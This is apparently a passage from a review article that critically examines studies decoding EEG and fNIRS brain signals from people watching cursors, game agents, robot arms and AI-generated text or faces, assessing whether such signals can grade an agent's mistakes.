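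Some evidence suggests that the brain responds to a bad move even when the move is expected. In the Berlin experiment, the cursor jumped at random, and from a node in the middle of the grid at most one jump in eight could go straight to the target. People predicting from experience should have been more surprised by a good jump than by a bad one, yet the response still followed the distance from the goal. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate and colleagues (2015) had people watch devices that moved at random at first and made fewer errors as they learned. Decoding accuracy averaged 72.5% to 74.3% in the three experiments and stayed about the same throughout, although errors went from common to rare. A decoder that relied only on the rarity of errors should have done worse at the beginning.

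Zander and colleagues nevertheless interpret their result as a kind of surprise. They suggest that people kept predicting a jump towards the target, the only appropriate one, because they had no other information. "Prediction" then means something closer to what should happen than to what usually happens, which removes much of the difference between being surprised by a jump and judging it wrong.

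Another objection, harder to answer, is that a decoder can separate two kinds of event without revealing which one caused the extra brain activity. The rare jump straight at the target may have stood out because it was rare and welcome, in which case the decoder was detecting hits and labelling everything else a miss. The German research funder DFG's record of the project, *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, lists a 2019 follow-up by the same group that reports "first indications" of separate brain processes for salience (how much a jump stands out) and valence (whether it is good or bad).

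The experiments described here provide almost no evidence about how the brain responds to surprising good moves, because they did not include such moves as a separate condition. A decoder can learn to tell good surprises from bad ones only if its training data contains both, with different labels. Otherwise, it may well flag an unusual but excellent move as a mistake, and a capable agent is likely to make some moves like that.

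### Watching games and robots

Xu and colleagues moved from a single cursor to agents playing three simple games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a nearby target. In Catch, a cart has to be under a falling egg. In Maze, the agent navigates a ten-by-ten grid. Five people silently watched each game for less than 15 minutes, with the agent acting every 1.5 seconds. The researchers tested whether a decoder trained on one game worked on another without retraining. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

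| Tested on | Trained on the same game | Trained on another game |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 (Catch), 0.69 (Wobble) |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 (Maze) |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 (Maze) |

Most of the signal carried over between Catch and Maze, but much more was lost between Wobble and Maze. A decoder trained on Wobble and tested on Maze kept only about half of its margin over chance. The transfer scores are also more trustworthy because the training and test data come from separate recordings. Transfer is useful because an experimenter can label errors in a game with a known best move, then use the decoder on a task where nobody knows the best move. But all three games use a small grid and show one step at a time, which is very different from a robot working in a kitchen.

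The researchers also analysed the maze results of 12 watchers individually. On average, the decoder correctly labelled 73% of the wrong moves and 70% of the right ones. These figures were 80% and 85% for the watcher with the best results, and 60% and 56% for the one with the worst. If one move in five is wrong, the average figures mean that about 38% of the moves the decoder flags as wrong are actually wrong.

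Detection accuracy averaged 77% when the agent moved into a wrong cell and 72% when it bumped into a wall and stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most detectable mistakes were moves into a wrong cell. Even the bump came with a visible blink, whereas an agent that fails to do something it should have done, such as asking before deleting a file, may give the watcher no event to react to.

Xu and colleagues argue that EEG is a better way to judge an agent's moves than pressing a button. They asked online workers to label a maze agent's moves with two keys and dropped everyone who labelled fewer than half of them. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the remaining workers labelled 74% of the right moves correctly but only 53% of the wrong ones. At one move every half second, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. The EEG decoder did much better on wrong moves and no better on right ones. However, the comparison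 is biased towards EEG because it sets anonymous workers at home against volunteers in a laboratory. A fair test would have the same people use both methods. The button data does show that people struggle to rate fast agents by hand, and most of the workers said they would need at least 1.5 seconds per move.

Researchers have repeatedly used one dataset on physical robots, which Ehrlich and Cheng published in 2019. It contains EEG from 12 people who watched a real robot's actions, some of which violated their expectations. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* used it for a cross-subject test, training a small neural network on eleven people at a time and testing it on the twelfth. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people and barely above chance for some. The researchers replayed the recordings as feedback for a simulated robot arm, so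 the feedback came from people who were not watching that arm.

Other studies also include people with weak signals. In one of the three experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, decoding did not exceed chance for one participant, even though the overall averages barely differed between tasks. Anyone using such a decoder would first have to test it on each observer, with actions already known to be correct or incorrect, because a good group average is weak evidence that it will work for a particular person.

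### Mistakes without a time stamp

In the cursor and game experiments, the decoder starts from the known time of each move. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) notes that most research on decoding these signals had worked this way, typically with two seconds or more between events. When a robot arm drifts off course, the decoder has no known time to start from.

A decoder that runs continuously therefore has two extra difficulties. It must avoid false detections during long stretches of ordinary watching, including when the brain responds to harmless events, but its training data may contain few examples of this. It must also recognise the response without being given its start time, so the peaks rarely fall at the same points in the decoder's input as they did in training. Mihić Zidar and colleagues ran their cursor decoder continuously over the same recording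 they had trained it on. Its output rose and fell throughout, instead of staying low between jumps. They also found no clear link between its output and the words of a conversation.

Batzianoulis and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a decoder runs continuously instead of using the known time of each judgement. Their 13 participants judged a robot arm that took a different path each time, and the joystick release gave the approximate moment of each judgement. When the decoder used that moment, it was right 84% of the time on the calibration data and 83% in the later live phase. When it ran continuously, accuracy fell to 71% and 70%. It typically detected the response about three quarters of a second after the release.

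The drop of 13 percentage points is more informative than the accuracies. In the live phase of the first of the two experiments, each person contributed about 61 good trials and 11 bad ones. If accuracy here means the share of all trials classified correctly, a decoder that labeled every trial good would have scored about 85%.

The 2019 experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to detect ErrPs live without event markers. *Feel Your Reach* recounts that the same group in Graz had earlier studied continuous detection in recordings of people steering a cursor with a joystick. In the 2019 experiment, people moved one hand on a table, hidden under a cover, and a robot's hand copied the movement on a larger scale. In the error trials, the robot stopped and its hand rose five centimetres. After 240 calibration trials, the decoder examined a new stretch of EEG every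 18 milliseconds and raised an alarm when two in a row looked enough like an error. If it raised an alarm after the robot had stopped, the person got control back.

The decoder detected 70% of the errors and raised no alarm in 86.8% of the correct trials. False alarms in the other 13.2% would still be frequent in use, at about four a minute while the robot makes no mistakes, because a correct trial lasted only two seconds on average. The participants never noticed the false alarms because the researchers chose not to let them interrupt the robot.

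The 70% includes some lucky hits, because an alarm at any time between the stop and the end of the trial counted as a detection. That window lasted roughly five seconds, so a decoder that raised alarms at random, at the rate seen in correct trials, would have caught about 30% of the errors. The real alarms clustered within a second of the stop in every participant, so luck explains only a small part of the result. Some participants also had a second cluster of alarms, possibly in response to the robot starting to move again.

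The task was also easier than supervising an agent, because the participants were steering, and losing control of a movement in progress is hard to miss. The stop was abrupt, so the program had a sharp response to detect, even though it was not given the timing. Slow errors lack this abrupt onset. Batzianoulis and colleagues point out that an earlier study of robots gradually veering off target always started the deviation at the same place, so the analysis had much of the timing information that would be missing in real use.

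### When sounds and vibrations disagree with the picture

Outside the laboratory, people hear and feel machines as well as see them. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026), 12 people watched an agent go through a maze. An arrow at each junction recommended a direction, and the agent either followed it or went another way. In some blocks, a tone or a vibration accompanied the move. When these agreed with the picture, a positive tone or weak vibration meant that the agent had followed the arrow, and a negative tone or strong vibration meant that it had not. In the conflicting blocks, these meanings were reversed. People pressed a button whenever they thought the agent had gone against the arrow.

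The best decoder, which used a single electrode, had these average accuracies:

| Added to the picture | Agreeing | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.7% | – |
| Tone | 88.1% | 82.1% |
| Vibration | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Both | 91.2% | 86.5% |

Conflict lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 6 percentage points in these comparisons. When sound and vibration were both present and only the vibration conflicted, the drop was 1.6 points and could have been chance. If a machine plays a cheerful sound while making a mistake, the watcher's brain response may therefore be harder to read, even if the watcher still notices the mistake.

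The accuracies are less convincing, because the researchers cut out the two kinds of trial differently. They aligned the error trials to the button press and the correct trials, which had no press, to the moment the agent reached the junction. The decoder could therefore score well by detecting the finger movement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although the scalp pattern looked more like an error response than a movement. The tones and vibrations cause a similar problem because they began at the junction. The brain's response to them came at a fixed point in every correct trial, but earlier or not at all in the error trials. That difference could by itself explain why accuracy was higher with an added tone or vibration than with the picture alone.

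The labels came from participants' button presses, so the decoder learned to recognise errors that people had reported. An "error" here meant disobeying the arrow, so under their instructions participants would have had to press the button even if the agent had sensibly ignored an arrow pointing into a dead end.

Batzianoulis and colleagues ran the kind of control this design lacks. Some of their participants only watched the robot while an operator held the joystick, and said afterwards which paths they had disliked. Their average brain response to those paths did not differ reliably from that of people who released the joystick themselves, and the two waves had a correlation of 0.87. Each participant who only watched contributed just 31 or so disliked paths, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is good evidence that the wave comes from judging the robot's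 path rather than from moving a hand.

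## Grading an agent's performance from blood flow in the prefrontal cortex

The EEG decoders did best when a mistake began abruptly, as when a cursor jumped or a robot suddenly stopped. Blood flow changes too slowly to time a single mistake, but it might still show whether an agent has been doing well or badly over the last several seconds, which is closer to what someone watching a drifting robot arm needs to know. The Tufts group tested this idea, and *Mapping fNIRS Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the group's paper, gives the design and full results.

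### What the volunteers did

The 25 volunteers were between 19 and 27 years old. Each of the three tasks had a watching version and a controlling version. In the first task, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it on a marked spot. The other two are video games. In Lunar Lander, a small craft has to land between two flags without crashing, and in Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly through the gaps in a row of pipes. Watchers observed an agent doing the task and reflected on its performance, while controllers did the task themselves with a keyboard or a game controller.

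Each person completed three or four of the six conditions, for two to five minutes each, and every condition had at least ten people. The researchers excluded two people from the analysis because of technical problems or a lack of consent to release their brain data. They chose the conditions at random but always ran the watching tasks first, so differences between watching and controlling could partly reflect practice, tiredness or having worn the headband for longer.

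The controlling conditions served as a comparison. A person steering the lander reacts to their own play, so only the watching conditions are directly relevant to judging an AI agent.

At the end, after taking off the headband, the volunteers rated the tasks on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire covering mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people felt they had done. They rated controlling as more demanding than watching on nearly every scale, especially for Lunar Lander. They gave the lowest ratings to watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, which they described as "boring". The group had hoped implicit feedback would involve a low workload, but a bored watcher may hardly react to what the agent does.

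### Making a good agent fail

In each attempt, the agent began by following a near-optimal policy, the rule that chooses an action based on the current state. At a random moment, which the researchers call the point of failure, it switched to bad actions.

In the two games, the policy gives every possible action a probability. The researchers moved the most likely action's probability to the least likely action. If the lander's policy gave its four actions probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the altered policy would never choose the first and would choose the last 75% of the time.

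The researchers made the robot arm fail in two ways. In the milder failure, they gave it a different goal, so it moved smoothly and quickly to the wrong place. In the worse one, they kept the goal but added random variation to the joint positions, which made the arm jerk and drop or throw the block. The table shows how attempts at each level typically turned out.

| | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Worst case |
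|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Cube on the mark | Smooth movement to the wrong place | Jerking, cube dropped or thrown |
| Lunar Lander | Lands between the flags | Lands outside them | Crashes |
| Flappy Bird | Clears more than 15 pipes | Clears 5 to 15 | Clears 5 or fewer |

### Three kinds of label

The binary label is 0 for good behaviour and 1 for everything after the point of failure. The three-level label also separates sub-optimal from worst-case behaviour. The continuous label measures how far each action was from good play.

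A task often has several good solutions, so the researchers compared each action with the choices of ten near-optimal policies. For the robot, the label is the average distance between the agent's action and theirs:

E = (1/10) × Σ (from k = 1 to 10) √( Σᵢ (πₖ(s)ᵢ − aᵢ)² )

Here aᵢ is one component of the agent's action, such as its movement along one axis, and πₖ(s)ᵢ is the same component of the action policy k would take in state s. Suppose the arm moves 0.4 units sideways. Six of the ten policies would have moved it 0.3 forward, and the other four would have moved it 0.1 sideways in the same direction. The distance to each of the six is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the distance to each of the four is 0.3. The label is the average distance, (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.42. An action that matched all ten policies would have a label of 0.

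For the games, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. When the agent's action is a single choice, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to that choice. A move scores 0.11 if the policy would make it 90% of the time and 4.6 if the policy would make it 1% of the time. The label is again the average over the ten policies.

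Averaging the distances to the ten policies' actions only partly allows for several good solutions. Suppose five policies would move the arm one unit left, the other five would move it one unit right, and both moves work. An arm that moves one unit left is at distance 0 from five policies and 2 from the rest, so its label is 1. An arm that doesn't move is at distance 1 from all ten, so its label is also 1. Using the distance to the nearest policy instead would give 0 to the arm that moves left and 1 to the idle one. How much this matters depends on how often the ten policies disagreed.

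### Scores on familiar and new people

The group trained four types of decoder and reported the main results for one of them, a small neural network. They balanced the classes by randomly discarding windows from the larger ones. The table gives the F1 scores. "Pooled" means the decoder had trained on other data from the same people, and "calibrated" means it had then trained further on 20% of the new person's data. The last row averages the rows above it.

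| | Binary: pooled | New people | Calibrated | Three-level: pooled | New people | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
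| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Santaniello and colleagues report pooled averages of 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three, slightly higher than the averages calculated from their table. They put chance at 50% and 33%. Decoders trained and tested on one person did better, with F1 scores of 0.79 for two levels and 0.75 for three, but none of them worked on anyone else.

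The binary score of 0.66 is hard to interpret because the group does not specify in the paper how they calculated F1. In a workshop paper from June 2025 on the same project, Santaniello and colleagues labelled a chart of their results "target class F1". If the scores cover only the bad class, labelling every window bad would score at least as well, but if they average over both classes, 0.66 is well above what any constant answer could score.

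On new people, some of the decoder's binary scores are above chance and others are below. The researchers cite the score of 0.54 for watching the robot as a sign that the decoder might transfer to new people. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, the group's 2026 follow-up, reports that at least 13 people did each robot task. At two to five minutes per person, that gives 260 to 650 non-overlapping six-second windows, before any are discarded. With 260 windows, luck becomes an unlikely explanation at an accuracy of about 55%, and with 650, at about 53%. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but a score of 0.54 is roughly at this threshold. It is also the best score from six conditions, and the best of six would usually be above chance even if the decoder were guessing. On the three-level version of the same task, the decoder scored 0.33, which is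 exactly chance.

Most of the three-level scores on new people are below chance, but the decoder did not necessarily read the signal backwards. If F1 averages over the classes, a decoder that gives nearly every window the same label scores well below 0.33, and as low as 0.17 if it gives them all the same label. Most of a new person's windows could get the same label if that person's readings are higher or lower overall than those in the training data.

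Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised the average F1 by 16.9% for two levels and 41.3% for three. The three-level figure is consistent with the table, where the average rises from 0.29 to 0.41, an increase of about 42% before the averages are rounded. For two levels, the average rises from 0.49 to 0.55, an increase of only 13%. Averaging the six separate increases gives 14%, and rounding in the table's scores could not raise that to 16%. The reported 16.9% may come from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

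Percentages also make the improvement look larger than it is, because the starting points are below chance. Calibrated decoders ended up 0.05 above chance when sorting performance into two levels and 0.07 above it with three. Some of the increase may come just from learning the new person's usual level of blood oxygen, which would stop the decoder from giving almost everything the same label. All 12 calibrated scores are above chance, but 0.52 to 0.57 on a balanced choice between good and bad is close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

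The gap between familiar and new people was widest for the decoders trained on the continuous label. Researchers score such predictions with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. On familiar people, R² averaged 0.77 for watching and 0.81 for controlling. The decoders failed on new people. In the condition with the best result after calibration, controlling Lunar Lander, R² was 0.01 without any data from the new person and 0.23 after training on 30% of that person's data.

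### Near-copies in the test data

The gap between familiar and new people could come from ordinary differences in their foreheads, how the headband sits, and possibly how they react to the same failure. It could also come from data leakage, if the training data contained near-copies of the test windows. The test on new people avoids this because it never uses the same person's recordings for both training and testing.

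The group set aside a fifth of its data for testing. The researchers don't say in their paper whether they kept the overlapping windows of each attempt together, or how they picked the 20% used for calibration. If they picked those windows at random, 36% of the remaining ones would have an immediate neighbour in the calibration data, ignoring the windows they discarded. The calibrated scores could then be too high as well. The group has released its data and code, so other researchers can rerun the analysis with whole attempts held out.

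Until someone does, the evidence for leakage is circumstantial. One sign is that the single-person decoders did almost as well on three levels as on two, although telling sub-optimal from worst-case behaviour as well as good from bad should be considerably harder. A decoder that recognises near-copies can reuse the label of the matching window, so the number of labels makes little difference. The workshop paper's results across conditions show the same pattern, with 76.7% for two levels and 72.2% for three, which the group itself found surprising.

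The continuous scores are also hard to reconcile with the binary ones. If the predictions and true values both followed a bell curve, an R² of 0.8 would put a window on the correct side of the median about 85% of the time. Yet decoders trained on the same people's recordings to classify performance as good or bad had an average F1 of only 0.66. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of label are not equivalent, and the group didn't discard data to balance classes in the same way for the continuous label. In the workshop paper, k-nearest neighbours and random forests generally did best at predicting the continuous label. Both are good at exploiting stored examples that closely resemble the test case.

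Slow drift may also raise the scores. The group's filter keeps fluctuations as slow as 0.001 cycles per second, or one cycle every 17 minutes. No task lasted longer than five minutes, so most of the gradual drift within a task would pass through the filter. A classifier could therefore use a window's mean to infer roughly when the window was recorded, and from that the label of the attempt it came from. The workshop paper identifies the mean and the skewness as crucial to high scores. A real blood response also changes the mean, so this finding fits both explanations.

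*The Tufts fNIRS Mental Workload Dataset & Benchmark* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project that also involved Robert Jacob, carefully separates training data from test data. The researchers recorded 68 people doing a memory task at different levels of difficulty. They put each 80-second block entirely in one set, so that no training window overlapped or was adjacent to a test window. They also criticised other researchers for not describing how they had divided their data.

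Under those rules, decoders trained on other people did better on average than decoders trained on the person being tested. With 64 other people in the training pool, the best decoder distinguished low from high memory load with 72.2% accuracy. Further training on the tested person's data did not improve average accuracy. In the agent study, single-person decoders did far better than decoders trained on other people, although in both studies the single-person decoders had only a few minutes of data to train on. Reactions to an agent may vary more between people than the effects of memory load do. Leakage within each person's recording would also produce this reversal.

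The comparison also suggests a more hopeful explanation for the poor scores on new people, which is that the agent study may have used too little data and windows that were too short. Huang and colleagues' best decoder reached 66.9% with only 16 other people in the pool, roughly the number available for each condition in the agent study, and more data helped. They also found that windows of about 30 seconds worked best, several times longer than the ones used to judge agents. A larger study in which the agent performs well or badly for half a minute at a time might therefore find a signal that transfers between people, although most failures in these tasks would end much sooner.

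Even if there was no leakage, the scores on familiar people are imprecise because there is little independent data. A fifth of a two-to-five-minute recording is 24 to 60 seconds, enough for only four to ten non-overlapping windows, so a single person's score means little on its own. For the pooled robot decoders, the same calculation gives roughly 50 to 130 independent test windows, and with so few the score could easily be off by 4 to 6 percentage points. The paper's table gives an uncertainty of ±0.005 for these scores, which probably describes something narrower, such as the variation between repeated training runs.

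Analysis choices had large effects on the scores. The neural network averaged 72.2% for three levels in the workshop paper and about 45% in the later one, with the same number of participants and the same three tasks. Some of the fall may be because the later analysis balanced the classes, which the earlier one had left for future work. In the workshop paper, reducing the features to the mean, skewness and standard deviation raised some scores from 72% to 86.3%. If the researchers chose those features by looking at the test results, part of that increase would be an artefact of the choice.

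The size of any leak in the Tufts scores is hard to guess. In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring the block structure of EEG workload data in cross-validation changed accuracy by up to 12.7% for one type of decoder and 30.4% for another. They also describe a check from *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, in which White and Power (2023) randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks. Accuracy did not fall when the split ignored the block structure. The equivalent check for the Tufts data would be to swap labels between whole attempts.

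### Judgement, crashes and boredom

If a careful reanalysis still finds a real signal, the decoder is detecting something that differs between good and bad attempts. That could be the watcher's opinion of the agent, but there are several other possibilities.

The failing agents looked different as well as performing worse. A lander crashing or an arm throwing a block is sudden and eye-catching, and might change a watcher's attention or pulse whatever the watcher thinks of the agent. The sub-optimal robot moved as smoothly as the good one, and only its destination was wrong, so a decoder that reliably separated these two could not be relying on jerky movement. In the workshop paper, sub-optimal behaviour was the hardest level to identify, at 67%, compared with 76% for optimal and 72% for worst-case behaviour. This pattern would be expected if the decoder relied on dramatic events, but the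 middle level of any scale is also the easiest to confuse with its neighbours.

In Flappy Bird, performance was tied to how long the attempt lasted. Worst-case attempts usually ended within five pipes and good ones went past fifteen, so a window from late in a long attempt almost always came from a good agent. A decoder could learn to detect signs of a recent restart or a long uneventful stretch instead of the watcher's judgment of the agent. If watchers' attention faded during long successful flights, the decoder might also learn to treat boredom as evidence of good play. It would then give high marks to an agent that was failing slowly and uneventfully.

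Santaniello and colleagues treat boredom mainly as a source of weaker signals, and suggest that it may explain why scores were slightly lower for watching than for controlling. Their table only partly supports this. When performance is graded on three levels, the pooled average score is 0.44 for watching and 0.46 for controlling, but with two levels watching scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.65. The largest gap is in Flappy Bird, where the three-level score was 0.35 for watchers and 0.51 for players. The two groups' two-level scores in that game were nearly identical, though inattention should have lowered the watchers' scores on both scales.

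People who controlled the agent gave the decoder further cues. They had to learn the controls at the start of the task, so they probably played badly early and well later, and any drift in the signal over time would help the decoder tell the two apart. They also moved their hands and worked harder when things went wrong. Blood oxygen behind the forehead also tracks mental workload, so a decoder may be able to grade a struggling player from effort alone. The link between performance and effort is weaker for people who only watched, although an arm that moves erratically is presumably harder to follow.

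The timing is a problem for every explanation that relies on a reaction to the failure. According to the workshop paper, the point of failure usually came only a few seconds before the attempt was lost. The blood response peaks five to six seconds after the event that causes it. If an arm fails for four seconds and the next attempt starts immediately, the response to the first bad action peaks during the new attempt, whose windows are labeled "good". The early rise of the response may be enough for a decoder to use, and some failures lasted longer. But a cue that was present before the failure began, such as drift, would be easier for the decoder to use. The group lists the delay among its limitations, and the 2026 follow-up, which uses four-second windows, leaves the problem to future work.

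A general reaction to poor performance should look similar whichever agent causes it. When Xu and colleagues trained an EEG decoder on one simple game and tested it on another, it kept at least half of its margin over chance. The Tufts group also tested its decoders on other tasks, and most performed poorly. The decoders may have learned cues specific to each task, such as the rhythm of Flappy Bird's restarts. It is equally possible that the signal was too weak for them to work on a new task.

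Santaniello and colleagues name three main limitations of their study. Some conditions had short attempts and few examples of certain classes, and balancing the classes by discarding data left less to learn from. Volunteers were less engaged in some of the watching tasks. fNIRS is also affected by noise, movement and differences between people. These problems would tend to make the decoders worse, so they might explain disappointing scores on new people. They do not address whether the good scores come from something other than the volunteers' judgement.

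The follow-up paper partly addresses this. It acknowledges that the labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment", because they are based on the assumption that the watcher agrees with a near-optimal policy. For example, a watcher may approve of an arm moving steadily towards the wrong spot until it is clear that the arm won't turn. The paper proposes labels that capture people's preferences more directly. A simple start would be to ask watchers to rate each attempt when it ends, which would give every recording one label from the watcher and one from the policies. Attempts where the two labels differ would show whether the decoder follows the watcher or the policies.

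## Mistakes the watcher does not notice

A watcher may approve of a robot arm that is heading for the wrong spot. Whether a brain recording can reveal the error depends on how the watcher's brain responded to it. An actual error is a mistake by the agent, judged by the facts or the goal of the task, whether or not the watcher consciously perceives it. An error registered without awareness changes the watcher's brain activity without the watcher noticing anything wrong. A reported error is one that the watcher signals, for instance by pressing a button.

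People often miss actual errors that they know enough to catch. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the first experiments on this illusion, in which people gave such answers to 52.3% of the distorted questions. A watcher can also perceive an error where there is no actual one, for example by objecting to an odd but safe route. Reports can differ from perception too, since a watcher whose hands are busy may never report a fault they perceived, and one who guesses may report a fault they didn't perceive.

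Errors that the watcher's brain registers without awareness would be the most useful to a supervisor, because asking the watcher could never reveal them. They are also the hardest to establish. *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) points out that researchers sort errors into noticed and unnoticed by asking people to signal them. An unreported error may therefore be one that the person half noticed. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2012) treats awareness as a decision, in which evidence of an error builds up until it reaches the person's threshold for reporting it. On that view, a weak brain response to an unreported error could reflect a doubt that the person did not report.

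### Reading false descriptions of pictures

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG while 27 people checked sentences for hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that AI models sometimes produce. The sentences came from descriptions of 60 photographs written by a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. From each description, the researchers took one true sentence and one with a clear mistake, such as a wrong object, number or position. They used GPT-4 to check that each sentence was plausible in itself, so that readers could tell it was false only by comparing it with the photograph.

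In each of the 120 trials, the participant looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a sentence one word at a time at 750 milliseconds per word, and then pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the photograph. Participants were right 84% of the time overall, and between 86% and 91% of the time on the different kinds of hallucination. These figures imply that the average participant missed about seven of the 60 false sentences and wrongly rejected about twelve of the 60 true ones.

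The researchers sorted the words into three groups: false words in sentences that the person rejected (caught), false words in sentences that the person accepted (missed), and true words in sentences that the person accepted. They then trained decoders to tell the groups apart, using either other recordings from the same person or recordings from the other 26 people. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for one of the three types of decoder, a support vector machine.

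| | Word: same person | Word: new person | Sentence: same person | Sentence: new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught against true | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Missed against true | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Caught against missed | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The first two rows suggest that the brain signal depends on whether people notice a false word, and that a false word they miss leaves no usable trace. The third row does not fit this explanation. If missed false words produced the same signal as true words, a decoder should separate caught words from missed ones almost as well as it separates caught words from true ones. But it separated caught words from missed ones no better than chance.

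The most likely explanation is a shortage of examples. With only about seven missed sentences per person, the decoders mostly learned to pick the more common group. The support vector machine recognised none of the missed words when distinguishing them from true words, and it labelled every word as caught when distinguishing missed words from caught ones. The score of 0.53 is therefore weaker evidence that the signal is absent than it appears. A better test would apply the decoder trained to tell caught words from true ones to the missed words, since this requires no missed words for training.

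Despite its high scores, the decoder flagged only 57% of the caught words in people in its training data and 37% in new people at the threshold it used. The new people had also read the same 120 sentences as everyone in the training data, so the decoder may have learned how people typically respond to those words. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the decoder on new sentences as well as new people.

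Every word in the top row came from a trial where the person pressed the right key. The researchers left out the true sentences that people wrongly rejected. Those would have shown directly how the decoder treats an error that a person perceives but that isn't there.

### Did the brain register the missed words?

In the averaged brain waves, false words that participants caught produced a stronger response than true words in all four time windows that Zhu and colleagues examined, starting 50 to 120 milliseconds after the word appeared. The difference was clearest over the centre of the scalp at 550 to 750 milliseconds, the P600 window. Caught false words also produced a stronger response than missed ones, first at the back of the head, then over central and parietal regions at 120 to 280 milliseconds, and again over the parietal region in the last window.

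The N400 is a brain wave that follows a word that does not fit. In its time window, brain signals did not differ significantly between the words people caught and the words they missed. The researchers therefore suggest that people who misjudged a sentence may "still subconsciously register semantic conflict" and go wrong at other stages of processing.

Their other results count against this. If the brain had registered the conflict, missed false words should have produced a different response from true words, but none of the 28 comparisons, across seven regions and four time windows, found a significant difference. Over the centre of the scalp, where the N400 difference between caught and true words was clearest, the p-value for missed against true words was 0.56. The difference between caught and missed words was just short of significant in five of the seven regions, with a corrected p-value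 of 0.057 against a limit of 0.05. The data therefore suggest that missed words lack the N400 effect. The researchers conclude that exposure to a hallucination is not enough to produce the enhanced responses, and that recognition seems to trigger them.

The study could still easily have missed a small unconscious response. An average over about seven trials is noisy. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, but the usual formula for a two-sided test with 27 people puts the effect size for that chance at about 0.56, before any correction for testing several regions.

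### Words as targets

The false word was the mismatch the participants were looking for. They could decide on "no" as soon as it appeared, but they could not confirm that a sentence was true until its last word. The decoder may have detected the moment of finding a target, which produces a strong brain response whether or not the target is an error. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility, citing earlier experiments in which words that answered a question, or were relevant to the task, produced larger responses than ordinary words.

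Without such a search, the response can be much smaller. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, people read for comprehension and answered 97% of the questions about the text correctly, so they were paying attention. Yet their responses to moral and semantic violations, taken together, did not differ reliably from their responses to neutral words in either the early window or the N400 window. The researchers had expected a larger N400 for semantic violations, but the average waves showed no visible difference. Other experiments do find an N400 in ordinary reading, as with coffee and dog, so the search cannot be the only cause of such responses.

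The 0.94 is therefore best taken as a score for alert checkers who have just studied the evidence. Someone casually reading a chatbot's answer would probably give a weaker signal, even for the errors they noticed. Researchers could measure the difference by giving people the same photographs and sentences but asking them to look for something else, such as words that name a colour.

### Faces that fool people

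Studies of AI-generated faces seem to offer the best evidence that the brain detects what people miss. Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (*Are you for real?*, 2022) showed 22 people a rapid stream of pictures, including real faces and realistic fakes, and used their EEG to decode which faces were real. At five pictures per second, decoding accuracy peaked at 52.1% (chance is 50%) about 200 milliseconds after a face appeared. The effect was small but reliable across the group, and it disappeared when the faces were upside down.

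People in the EEG experiment pressed a button when a dot in the middle of the screen turned red. They were not asked whether the faces were real, and learned only afterwards that many pictures were fake. The evidence that people cannot tell the faces apart comes from an online experiment with different participants, who judged 63% of the realistic fakes to be fake, but also 69% of the real faces. Their sensitivity (d′, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the difference) was −0.17, so they did respond to a difference between the two kinds of face but labelled them the wrong way round. Reversing every answer would have made them right 53% of the time, about as often as the EEG decoder. The comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the brain held information that people's answers did not.

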